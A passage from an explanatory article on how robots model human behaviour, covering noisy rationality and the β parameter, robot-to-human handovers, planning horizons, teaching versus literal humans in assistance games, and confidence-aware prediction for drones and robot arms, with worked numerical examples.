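Language models might supply the missing human behaviour more cheaply than recordings. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training future assistants with a language model that plays the user. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared language models with people who had to discover the recipes for potions. Many people tried the ingredients in the order they appeared on screen, on average about 13 times each, though this varied widely. None of the models showed a similar bias, even when the researchers cut the models' memory to roughly human limits, so an assistant that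 had practised only with these models would have no experience of one of the most common habits in the experiment.

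## How far ahead people think when handing over a mug or teaching a robot

People repeat bad choices out of habit, but also because a choice can look good at the time and cause trouble only later. Someone taking a mug from a robot arm may use the grip that is most comfortable at that moment, then have to twist her wrist to put the mug on a shelf. In a noisily rational model that adds up her comfort over the whole task, that grip counts as a random error, although she may use it every time.

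The basic model also assumes that she is thinking only about the mug. If she knows the robot is learning from her, she may choose a movement partly to teach it.

### Making the comfortable grip the right one

In *Implicitly Assisting Humans to Choose Good Grasps in Robot to Human Handovers* (Bestick, Bajcsy and Dragan, 2016), participants took an object from a robot and placed it at a goal location. The reward function was the negative of the discomfort of the person's arm posture. Dragan explains that the researchers modelled people as short-sighted collaborators who minimise discomfort at the handover without considering the goal.

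For each way it could hold the object, the robot predicts the person's grip and adds up her discomfort at both moments. It then picks the hold with the lowest total. The calculation is nested like the merging car's, but here the robot uses its influence to benefit the person.

Suppose someone can take a mug by the handle or by the rim, and gripping the handle makes the shelf awkward to reach. The robot can point the handle towards her or away from her. The discomfort scores below are invented for illustration:

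| Robot's hold | Person's grip | Discomfort when taking it | Discomfort when placing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle towards her | Handle | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Handle towards her | Rim | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Handle away from her | Handle | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Handle away from her | Rim | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

If the handle points towards a short-sighted person with β = 1, she compares an immediate discomfort of 1 for the handle with 2 for the rim, and takes the handle 73% of the time. Her total discomfort averages 5.9. If the handle points away, she compares 4 with 2.5 and takes the rim 82% of the time, and her total discomfort averages 4.7. The robot should therefore turn the handle away, even though this makes both grips less comfortable at first. A robot that expected her to think about the shelf would point the handle towards her, because it would predict that she takes the rim 98% of the time.

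Random error can't explain the 73%, because the handle is the worse option over the whole task. Planning over a shorter horizon makes the handle look better, and so can produce the same mistake every time.

The researchers tested the method in simulation and with real participants, and found that the robot led people to choose better grips. But people are not always so short-sighted when they grasp things. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologist David Rosenbaum and colleagues found that people will pick up a bar with an awkward underhand grip if this lets them finish in a comfortable position. Waiters do much the same when they turn over an upside-down glass.

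A designer who is unsure how far ahead people look can compare the discomfort each wrong assumption would cause. In the mug example, turning the handle away causes a person who plans ahead about 0.4 points of extra discomfort, while pointing it towards a person who doesn't plan ahead causes about 1.2. With these scores, assuming short-sightedness is safer unless more than about three quarters of people plan ahead.

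### Learning what is comfortable

In the 2016 study the robot's designers had simply written down a plausible formula for discomfort. Bestick, Pandya and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, had the robot learn it instead, since people differ in strength and some have restricted movement. They assume that each person has a neutral arm posture q*, and that discomfort grows with the squared distance of each joint from it:

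C(q) = Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − qᵢ*)²

Here qᵢ is the angle of joint i and wᵢ is how much the person minds moving that joint. The choice set contains every posture in which she could reach the object, and the probability that she takes it in posture q is proportional to exp(−C(q)). This is noisy rationality with β set to one. After each handover the robot updates its beliefs about q* and the weights.

The robot's hold on the object determines which postures the person can use to take it, and the robot can learn from the person's choice only if more than one posture is possible. A *passive* robot always uses the hold it currently expects to be most comfortable for the person, so anything it learns is incidental. An *active* robot picks the hold with the highest expected information, like the car that edges towards another driver to find out whether she is paying attention.

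In 50 simulated trials with a two-jointed arm, the active robot learned faster than the passive one. The difference was largest for the weights, where the passive robot did not come close to the correct values within five handovers. But the active robot's questions made the simulated person less comfortable. People might accept this during a short training session with a robot they will use for years, but find it annoying when they only want a cup of tea. The researchers also ran a user study and concluded that active learning can be faster in practice, but that its advantage depends on which objects the robot has available.

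The learned formula has no term for what the person does with the object next. If she bends her wrist now to make it easier to reach a shelf afterwards, the robot will infer that she likes bending her wrist. It may then offer her objects at the same awkward angle even when there is no shelf. So the robot needs some information about how far ahead she plans before it can learn her preferences correctly.

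### How short the horizon is

Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, measured planning in a task where looking ahead helps. Participants managed a farm on an alien planet and had ten rounds to bring five measures of the farm close to a target. They did this by changing the levels of inputs such as nutrients and pesticides, and every change carried a penalty. The screen showed how the variables affected one another, so a perfect planner could have worked out the whole sequence of changes at the start.

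The researchers recruited 180 people online and analysed the 111 who passed the attention checks and seemed to understand the task. The score combined the final distance from the target with a penalty for the changes, so lower was better. The participants' median score was 116.0, compared with 4.7 for the optimal planner.

The researchers then fitted several models to each participant. Some models assumed that people look only one round ahead, some that they plan all ten rounds but ignore most of the connections between variables, and some that they have both limits. The researchers estimated that models with a one-round horizon best described 67% of people, while the optimal model best described about 1%. People who seemed to plan ahead with a simplified picture of the farm did better than those who seemed to use the full picture but look only one round ahead (median scores of 112.0 and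 161.6).

The comparison included no model with a horizon of two or three rounds, so the one-round result may show only that people's horizon is closer to one round than to ten. The horizon surely also depends on the task, since a person who can't plan ten rounds of alien farming may still be able to think ahead to putting a mug on the shelf.

### Estimating how much someone thinks

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) estimate from data how much planning a person does. They describe a traveller in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. When both are easy to find, she goes to the orange star. In another maze the orange star is just as close but the route is harder to work out, and she goes to the blue one. Noisy rationality predicts the same behaviour in both mazes, because its probabilities depend on how good each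 option is and not on how hard that is to work out.

Their model gives each person an *inference budget*, the number of steps for which she runs some planning method before she acts. The robot doesn't know the budget, so it averages over the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ p(n) πₙ(a | s)

Here n is the budget, p(n) is the probability that this person has that budget, and πₙ is the policy she would follow after n steps of planning. A program adjusts p(n), and if necessary the reward function, to make the observed actions as probable as possible.

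Computing πₙ separately for every n would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use *anytime* algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A program that searches 20 moves ahead first passes through depths 1 to 19, so the same search also produces the policies for those depths.

The idea was tested in a maze, a language game and chess. In the maze and the language game, the comparison model is noisily rational. In chess, it is a search with a fixed amount of planning and a fitted parameter for how much it relies on a first guess at good moves.

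| Task | Comparison model | Inference budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Next move in a maze (simulated agents) | 20% | 44% |
| Colour the speaker meant, players grouped by skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour the speaker meant, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Next move in chess, players grouped by rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |

The large gain in the maze is the least informative, because the researchers created the agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The result shows that the method can recover budgets when its assumptions are true. The noisily rational model was also a weak baseline, since guessing evenly among four directions would be right 25% of the time.

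With real people, the gains in accuracy were tiny, and grouping the language game by difficulty made the budget model slightly worse. In chess, a model that only copied human moves scored 42.06%, and adding a fixed-length search raised the score to 43.64%. Most of the improvement therefore came from including planning at all, and much less came from estimating how much planning each group did.

The estimated budgets are more useful. They were larger for stronger chess players, against stronger opponents, and in games that allowed more time. Noisy rationality would give a hurried player a lower β, but that wouldn't indicate which mistakes she is likely to make. A small budget predicts that she will find the obvious good moves and miss the ones that need a long calculation. A robot using this estimate could give her a hint at the start of a difficult stretch and otherwise leave her alone. Jacob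 and colleagues suggested this kind of help for the traveller in the maze but did not test it.

In the language game, the budget measured how far people reasoned about each other. A speaker saw three colours and had to describe one so that a listener could pick it out. If two of them were purplish, "purple" wouldn't tell the listener which one was meant, and a speaker who anticipated this might say "blue" for the bluer one. Each unit of the budget was one more step of this reasoning. The fitted model used such reasoning only in the hardest rounds of the game, and treated the weakest players as entirely literal and the stronger ones as only partly literal.

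### Showing and doing

Demonstrating a task to a robot raises the same problem as describing a colour. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues (2016) had people move through a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or lost them points. They asked some participants just to do the task, and others to show an observer which colours were safe. Someone doing the task takes any good route, while someone showing it may detour onto an orange tile to make clear that orange is safe.

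An observer who takes this detour at face value may conclude that she likes orange tiles, or that she is careless and has a low β. To interpret it correctly, the observer has to know that she was teaching. Researchers describe the possibilities with two kinds of person and two kinds of robot:

- The *literal human* does the task as if nobody were learning from it.
- The *literal robot* assumes a literal human. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works this way.
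- The *teaching human*, or *pedagogic* human in most papers, considers what a literal robot would infer from each action and do next.
- The *pragmatic robot* assumes a teaching human and interprets her actions accordingly.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) built both kinds of reasoning into one model in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. The setting is an *assistance game*, in which the human and the robot share a reward function but only the human knows what it is. The human still follows the noisily rational formula, but the value of an action now depends on the robot's belief b:

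P(a | s, b) ∝ exp(βQ(s, b, a))

Q includes what the robot will do after it sees the action and updates b. The robot's update in turn depends on this formula, so the two definitions are circular. The researchers solve them together, so that the human's predictions of how the robot will learn and the robot's predictions of how she will teach are both correct.

In one kitchen example, a person wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot doesn't detect its error from this. A pragmatic robot infers that she probably wants soup, because someone who wanted salad and knew the robot was watching would have added the spinach. Both robots observe the same actions and differ only in how they interpret them.

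The computation is difficult because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of problems in which one round of this reasoning is enough.

### Two blocks to go

Their example is a tower-building task. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. One target shape, which I'll call the wide one, needs both new blocks at the side. The tall one needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correctly placed block earns a point and each misplaced one loses a point.

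If the person wants the wide shape, she must place her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either place is equally good, so a literal human picks each half the time. Let b be the probability that the robot first gives to the wide shape. When a literal robot sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives it

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

At b = 20% this is only 33%, so the robot still rates the tall shape as more likely and puts the last block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side, so it builds the tall shape either way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit on what the robot can learn an *inference ceiling*. A higher β doesn't remove it, because the 33% is already calculated for a perfectly rational human.

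A teaching human thinks about how the literal robot will respond. Suppose she imagines that it also chooses noisily, with a β of 1. If she wants the tall shape, starting on top earns the team an average of 1.76 points and starting at the side earns 1.32, because a block on top makes the robot certain which shape she wants. If she wants the wide shape, starting at the side earns 0.68 points and starting on top earns −0.24. The tie is gone, and each shape now has its own best first move. A pragmatic robot that follows the same reasoning can take a block at the side as a sign that she wants the wide shape.

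This signal is stronger the more reliably she acts on it. If her own β is 5, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's probability for the wide shape from 20% to 71%, and the robot correctly builds it. If her β is 2, the probability rises only to 42%, and the robot still builds the tall shape.

The signal also depends on her imagining a noisy robot. A literal robot that never made mistakes would build the tall shape after either move, so she would have no reason to prefer one. If she imagines a robot with a β of 5 instead of 1, the two moves differ by less than 0.1 points for either shape. The pragmatic robot's probability then rises only from 20% to 26%, even if her own β is 5. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that in cases like this the person's β must grow exponentially with the robot's to keep the signal clear.

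The researchers prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result for perfectly rational players under two conditions. The teaching human's best actions for different goals must not overlap, and signalling must not make the team do worse. Their program checks both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. Many tasks don't meet these conditions, such as those where one action is the best signal for two goals. The researchers did not test their results on people, so the results don't show that anyone placing a block would think of the code.

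### When the robot expects the wrong kind of person

Suppose that one person in five wants the wide shape and that the robot knows this. If everyone is otherwise perfectly rational, each combination of human and robot builds the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 80% | 60% |
| Teaching human | 80% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does worst when the person isn't teaching. Half of the literal humans who want the tall shape start at the side, and the robot infers that they want the wide one.

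Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the results always come in this order when the human and the robot share a reward. Let U be the team's average reward, with the human listed first:

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teaching human, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the team's result. The teaching human is the best response to a literal robot, so replacing her with a literal human can't improve the result either. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so a pragmatic robot can do no better with that human. If the robot wrongly assumes a literal human, the team therefore does at least as well as if the human really were literal. If it wrongly assumes a teaching human, the team gets the worst result of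 the four pairings.

A pragmatic robot can still do better than a literal one. In the example with the blocks, it has the higher average if more than half of people teach. But when Milli and Dragan compared the two robots on human demonstrations from the experiment with coloured tiles, the literal robot did better even with the participants who had been asked to teach. By the theorem, this could not have happened if those participants had taught exactly as modelled. People teach in their own ways, so a robot that assumes one particular way of teaching will misread some of them.

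Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge this criticism and answer that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to the person, whether or not its model of her is accurate. The table supports them in one respect. The literal robot scores 80% because it always builds the tall shape, so the fifth of people who want the wide one cannot get it. With the pragmatic robot, anybody can get either shape by making the right first move. The literal robot may be the better default for someone who uses it once, but the case for it is weaker when someone works with it every day, because she can learn which move to make.

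### People who adapt to the robot

People change how they work with a robot after very few attempts. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) describes an experiment by Käppler and colleagues in which a robot handed each participant a cup four times in a row. The robot adjusted the handover point to the position of the participant's hand for some people and used a fixed point for others. The researchers saw motor learning and adaptation over the four handovers. A model of a person fitted to their first handover may therefore be out of date by the fourth.

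Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Collaborative Tasks*, give the robot a model of how a person adapts to it. A person and a robot have to carry a table through a door, and one of them must go backwards. It is better for the robot to face the door so that its sensors have a clear view, but a newcomer may not know this and may start turning the table the other way. The modelled person remembers the last few moves, and when the robot's way differs from hers, she switches to it with a probability called her *adaptability*.

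The robot can estimate how adaptable a person is by briefly keeping to its own plan and seeing whether she switches to it. Suppose she is equally likely to be flexible, switching 80% of the time, or stubborn, switching 10% of the time. The chance that she switches is then 45%. If she refuses once, the probability that she is flexible falls to 18%, and if she refuses twice, to about 5%. After two refusals, the chance that she will switch next time is only 13%, and the robot may do better to give in and go backwards. In the experiments, teams using this approach were more effective than teams whose robot only adapted to the person, and people still trusted the robot.

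In this model, the person switches between a few ready-made ways of doing the task, with no reason given for the switch. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, adds a reason in the same year. The person best-responds to the robot, but she starts with a wrong idea of what it can do, and her reward function changes as she learns. The robot can choose the action that works best given her current understanding, or one that shows her what it can do and helps the team later. Teams did significantly better with this robot than with robots designed on the assumption that people would adapt completely.

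People have to read a robot's intentions to adapt to it. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) uses the same choice formula to model what a pedestrian infers from a robot's path. The probability she gives to each possible intention is proportional to exp(−C/λ), where C is the cost the path would have if the robot had that intention, and λ represents her inattention and corresponds to 1/β. If she is staring at her phone, λ is large and every intention seems about equally likely to her. A robot can make its true intention easier to recognise by taking a path that makes that intention stand out from the others.

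They tested this with 45 people who repeatedly passed a slow robot in a hallway two metres wide. In different trials, the robot's movements signalled its destination, the side on which it would pass, or nothing. Of the three versions of the passing-side signal, one used a side chosen at random in advance, and the other two adapted to where the person was going.

On a nine-point scale of competence, people gave the two adaptive versions 5.75 and 5.66, compared with 5.05 for the robot that signalled nothing and 4.62 for the one that signalled its destination. People also changed speed most abruptly when the robot signalled its destination. That signal was of little use in this experiment, because walkers needed to know which side to take and could already see that the robot was always going to the other end of the hallway.

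People may have rated the adaptive robots higher because the robots moved out of their way, not because the robots' movements were easier to interpret. The random-side version scored 5.05, the same as the version with no signal, although people walked more smoothly with it. Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between any of the versions. In a second study, also with 45 people, the signals still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, but did not consistently improve their ratings of the robot.

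## A drone near a pedestrian and the estimation of β

The corrections described so far each add one human tendency to the model, such as caution, habit or a short planning horizon, but no list of tendencies would include a coffee spill on the floor of a particular room. Fisac and colleagues therefore kept a very simple model, in which a person walks straight to her goal, and had their drone estimate β as it watches her. The estimate rises when her steps fit the model, and the forecast of her path narrows. If her steps stop fitting, the estimate falls, the forecast spreads out, and the drone usually leaves her more room.

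In this role, β is called *model confidence*. A pedestrian who walks around a spill is acting sensibly, and her path looks erratic only to a drone that doesn't know about the spill. In McFadden's derivation of the choice formula, β also reflects what the observer can't see rather than a fault in the person.

### Updating β after every step

The drone keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale. After each movement it applies Bayes' rule:

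b_new(β) = P(a | s, β) b(β) / Σ P(a | s, β′) b(β′)

Here s is the person's position, a is the movement she made, and P(a | s, β) comes from the choice formula. The sum runs over all the values of β on the list.

Take the walker who is three metres from the door and can step one metre in any of four directions. Suppose the drone considers only β = 1 and β = 3, and starts with 50% on each:

| Her step | Probability if β = 1 | Probability if β = 3 | New probability that β = 1 |
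|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 57% | 94% | 38% |
| To the right | 18% | 2.9% | 86% |
| Back | 8% | 0.2% | 97% |

If she steps to the right, the drone weights its two forecasts by 86% and 14%. It then predicts a 12% chance that she steps right again, compared with 1.5% if it had held β at 3. With β fixed at 10, the drone would have given her first step to the right a probability of about 1 in 110,000, so a 1% limit on collision risk would have allowed it to fly there.

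The drone looks further ahead by repeating the calculation from every position she might have reached. This gives a map of the probabilities of her position at each future moment, and the planner rejects any point on the drone's path where the chance of a collision is above 1%.

The drone has to discount old evidence, or it would react too slowly. Without this discounting, 20 steps straight ahead would put the odds in favour of β = 3 at tens of thousands to one, and a sidestep would barely change them. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities drift back towards equality between observations. If they drift a tenth of the way each time, a long straight walk still leaves about 12% on β = 1. One step to the right raises this to 45%, and a second raises it to 88%. Those two steps take two seconds at walking pace, during which the drone can fly half a metre. The real system takes measurements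 more often, but the designer still faces a tradeoff, because faster drift helps the drone respond sooner to real changes but also makes it lose confidence in its predictions after small wobbles.

The drone can also estimate β and the person's goal together, by keeping a probability for each combination of the two. If she turns from the door towards the window, and both are on its list of goals, a high β with the window as her goal explains her steps, so the forecast stays narrow. If she heads for somewhere that isn't on the list, her steps look noisy whichever goal the drone considers, so its estimate of β falls for every goal.

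### Sixteen walkers and three versions of the drone

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking in three settings, 48 walks in all. They replayed each recording while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same space. One version estimated β, another fixed it at 0.05, and a third fixed it at 10.

| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Time the drone took |
|---|---|---|
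| Straight walk to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Coffee spill unknown to the drone | Largest when it estimated β | Shortest when it estimated β |
| Two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter when it estimated β |

Estimating β therefore helped when the model was wrong and did no harm when it was right. But the two fixed values were extremes, and the researchers did not try a moderate one such as 1, which might have removed much of this advantage. The recorded walkers also could not react to the drone. The researchers did fly a real quadcopter near a person, but only as a demonstration.

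Oddly, in the setting with the spill, the drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than the one that estimated β, although it used the least confident forecast and should have been the most cautious.

A likely reason is that a very low β describes someone who picks a new direction at random at every step. Such a person mostly stays near where she started, rather than being equally likely to end up anywhere. In the four-direction example with β = 0, the chance that she takes four steps in a row to the right is only 0.4%. The drone could therefore plan to be four metres to her right in four seconds' time, even if she is walking steadily that way. It would change its plan after her first step, when the chance that she completes all four rises to 1.6%.

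A wide forecast also spreads the probability thinly, so past a certain point, more uncertainty makes this kind of planner less cautious. The drone's room was 3.66 metres square, and a collision meant flying inside a 30-centimetre square around the person. If she were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance of a collision at any given spot would be about 0.7%. That is under the limit, so with no information about her position, the planner would let the drone fly anywhere. The planner does add a margin for the drone's own tracking errors, which raises the figure but doesn't remove the general problem.

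The total risk of a path can also exceed the 1% limit, because the planner uses the highest risk at any single moment as its estimate for the whole path. A path with ten moments at 0.9% each would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic, and rely on frequent replanning to catch a growing risk in time.

### Pushes that a robot arm cannot explain

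The same idea can stop a robot from learning the wrong thing from a person. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a seven-jointed arm that carries a cup and adjusts its reward function when someone pushes it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to full demonstrations.

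Suppose the robot arm's reward function includes the cup's distance from the table but not its angle. Someone twists the arm to keep her coffee level, which also lowers the cup a little. An ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup nearer the table.

A person who only wanted the cup lower would have pushed straight down, because that takes the least effort. So the arm works out the gentlest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount, and compares the two:

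β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is her push, u* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect, k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and λ is how much she minds effort. Suppose k = 2, λ = 1, and a push straight down with strength 1 would have lowered the cup just as far. Then β̂ is 4.8 if she pushed with strength 1.1, slightly off vertical, and 0.33 if she pushed with strength 2, mostly sideways.

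The arm then turns β̂ into a probability *p* that its known features explain the push, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It multiplies its usual learning step by *p*:

new weights = old weights − αp(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

Φ stands for the features of a trajectory, each weight is the cost of one feature, and α sets the speed of learning. If *p* is 1, the arm learns from the push as usual, and if *p* is 0, it gives way to the push without learning from it.

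In a user study, 12 people corrected either the height of the cup or its angle. For each, the arm's model included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. When the feature was missing, the version that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired trajectory than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001), but there was no difference when the feature was included. Participants also noticed less unintended learning when β was estimated (p = 0.0046), but they did not find that the arm understood the task better or completed it more as they wanted. This is to be expected, since ignoring a push meant to correct the cup's angle does not level the cup.

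The demonstrations showed that β can be misleading. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, a feature missing from the arm's model. From one starting position, β was correctly low. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid a laptop, which the model did include, so the arm inferred with confidence that these people were protecting the laptop.

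The opposite error appeared when people had to keep the cup close to the table. The arm's model included this feature and scored it by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point, so the ideal movement was to drop to the table at once and stay there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, as they would when carrying coffee. Single demonstrations therefore appeared noisy under the model, and the purpose became clear only when all 12 were used.

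Giving the arm more features would leave fewer pushes unexplained but make false explanations more common, because a longer list is more likely to contain a feature that fits by accident. Bobu and colleagues think that only more input, and more varied input, can solve this.

### What a low estimate leaves open

From a low β, the robot can infer that something is wrong but not what. Suppose the walker turns off the straight path to the door. She may be avoiding a spill and will be back on course in a second or two. She may be heading for a window that isn't on the drone's list and will keep going. Or she may be on the phone and wandering about. The drone makes the same vague forecast in all three cases.

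This wastes information. The drone will treat someone walking steadily to an unlisted window as erratic all the way there, even though she is easy to predict. A rule that people keep going in the same direction would predict her path better than a random walk. Similarly, in the maze experiments, a model with too few goals could account for detours only by lowering β.

Fisac and colleagues suggest using a drop in β as a signal to re-estimate the rest of the model. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could stop and ask what they meant. That seems practical for a kitchen robot arm that someone is trying to teach, but much less so for a drone flying near a passer-by.

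A high β does not prove that the model is right. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulates a driver who wants to go at 25 metres per second but is behind an automated car doing 20. A car that only observed her estimated her preferred speed at 19.86 after 50 seconds, because she appeared content to drive at 20. When the car spent half its time probing her reactions, its estimate reached 23.56. The method estimates preferred speed rather than β, but it shows how behaviour can fit a wrong model well, in this case because the car was in the driver's way.

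### Robots that cannot find a way through

When several people share a room, wide forecasts can leave a robot with nowhere to go. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, encountered this problem with a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. Earlier systems of this kind moved slowly and handled at most two people, because the calculations took too long. Lu and colleagues follow 8,192 imaginary copies of each person in parallel on a graphics processor, each copy with its own β and goal. They can update the forecast about 125 times a second for one person and about 11 times for five.

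Speed did not stop the robot from being too cautious, because the forecasts filled most of the free space. The researchers fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone who appeared on camera to be standing still. This is usually reasonable, but for someone who may be about to set off, it brings back the near-zero probabilities that noisy rationality was supposed to remove.

The robot reached 1.1 metres per second among people, with some near-misses. Lu and colleagues attribute the near-misses to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. They also saw people change course because of the robot, which the model doesn't allow for. Two design choices may have added to the risk. The planner heavily penalised a position only if the chance of a collision there was at least 10%, ten times the drone's limit. And where forecasts for several people overlapped, it used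 the highest one instead of combining them. If three people each had a 9% chance of being at the same spot, the planner would use 9%, although the chance of meeting at least one of them is about 25% if they move independently.

*Worst-case* methods assume nothing about what people want. They calculate everywhere a person could reach at top speed and keep the robot out of that whole area. This protects someone who suddenly turns round for no reason, as long as she doesn't exceed the assumed speed. But in the drone's room, a person walking from the middle at one metre per second can reach any corner within 2.6 seconds, while the drone needs about 15 seconds to fly from one wall to the other. A planner that required a completely safe path across would find none while she was there.

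Fisac and colleagues use worst-case analysis only for the drone. They calculate in advance how far wind and the limits of its motors could push it off its planned path, and put a box of that size around it. This gives a firm guarantee about the drone's movements, but the guarantee about the person's movements depends on how accurate the forecast is.

A robot can also use its confidence in a predictor to decide how much of the worst case to prepare for. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), a car adjusts the region it must avoid according to how well a neural network has been predicting another driver's behaviour. In one case study, the car approaches a junction at 21 metres per second with the right of way, and another car pulls out early. The network had predicted that the other car would stay put because the cars around it had stopped. With the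 confidence estimate, the approaching car detects the danger 47.8 metres (2.3 seconds) before the stop line. Without it, the car detects the danger only 5.83 metres before the line and crashes despite braking as hard as it can. The predictor was not a noisily rational model, so tracking confidence does not depend on the choice formula.

A high β does not mean the same thing in all of these papers. In *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023), an infinite β means that the car ignores its prediction model and treats every acceleration as equally likely.

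### A different β in every place

If everyone who crosses the room sidesteps at the same spot, a drone that estimates one β for each person has to be surprised again every time. It would do better to learn that its model fails *there*. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function β(s), so that people can be reliable in some states and erratic in others:

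P(trajectory) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s)C(s))

C(s) is the cost of state s, and the sum runs over the states on the path. Lerner gives several people the same cost function but separate β functions, because cost and β are multiplied together and their effects cannot be separated using data from one person.

Letting β vary by state causes a problem when the model is applied to whole paths. Suppose two routes both take ten minutes, but people are more error-prone on the second, so β is 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The weights are exp(−10) and exp(−5), so the model predicts that people will choose the second route by 148 to 1. Lowering β makes a state's cost count for less, so the model predicts that people will favour places where they make mistakes. Using β(s) in the formula for single steps avoids this, because it then affects only how carefully the pedestrian chooses once she is in that state.

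Lerner recovered the correct parameters from simulated agents in a small grid but did not run the planned experiments with people. It is still unknown whether human errors depend enough on location to justify the extra parameters.

### Estimating how someone reasons during shared control

In shared control, a person and a robot steer the same machine at the same time, so a wrong model of the person immediately affects how the machine moves. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) estimate which of several kinds of reasoning the person is using. They prepare five policies in advance. In the simplest, the person acts as if the robot gave no help. In each of the others, she responds to a robot that expects the next simpler kind of person.

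While the two work together, the robot predicts the machine's movement under each policy and adds up the prediction errors. The probability of policy *j* is proportional to exp(−βE_j), where E_j is the total error for that policy. Here β sets how strongly errors count, and it is fixed rather than estimated by the robot.

This worked faster in one task than in the other. In a standard control problem, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated mixtures of policies fell from 0.47 to 0.002 within eight seconds for one type of simulated person. With a simulated two-jointed arm, the divergence for the same type fell from 0.95 to 0.60 after ten seconds and was still 0.48 after a minute. In both tasks the researchers gave all past evidence full weight, so the estimate would be slow to adjust if a person changed her approach halfway through.

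In the control problem, a robot that planned for the whole mixture had a 40% lower total cost than one that responded only to the most likely policy, partly because it did far less itself. The simulated person had to put in about 4% more effort.

All the simulated people drew their actions from the same five policies that the robot stored, and the robot knew the goal. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues state that the method cannot identify behaviour outside these five. The probabilities cannot reveal such behaviour either, because they depend only on the differences between the policies' errors. At β = 1, policies with errors of 0, 1 and 2 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do policies with errors of 10, 11 and 12. The robot is equally confident in both cases, although none of its policies describes the person in the second. To get a warning like the one a low β gives the drone, the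 robot would also have to check whether its smallest error is too large.

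## Inferring what a person wants from imperfect choices

When a drone wrongly predicts where a pedestrian is going, her next few steps usually reveal the error. The consequences last longer when a robot uses a wrong model of human behaviour to infer someone's goals, because it may then pursue the wrong goal on that person's behalf.

Suppose a woman can buy bread at a near shop or a far one. The far shop is worth two points more to her, even counting the walk, but she is impatient and always stops at the near one. A household robot assumes noisy rationality with β = 0.5. It starts with a 50% probability that she prefers the near shop by two points and a 50% probability that she prefers the far shop by two points. After her first visit to the near shop, the robot's probability that she prefers it rises to 73%, and after five visits it reaches 99.3%.

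The robot is right that she will probably go to the near shop again, but when it shops for her, it brings home the bread she likes less. If it had known about her impatience, it would have expected her to stop at the near shop whichever bread she preferred, and its estimate of her preference would still have been 50% after five visits. To learn more, it would have to see her choose between shops that are equally far away.

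*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar example on a grid. A simulated person heads for a small reward nearby because the larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the near reward can't be much smaller than the far one.

### Opposite goals with identical behaviour

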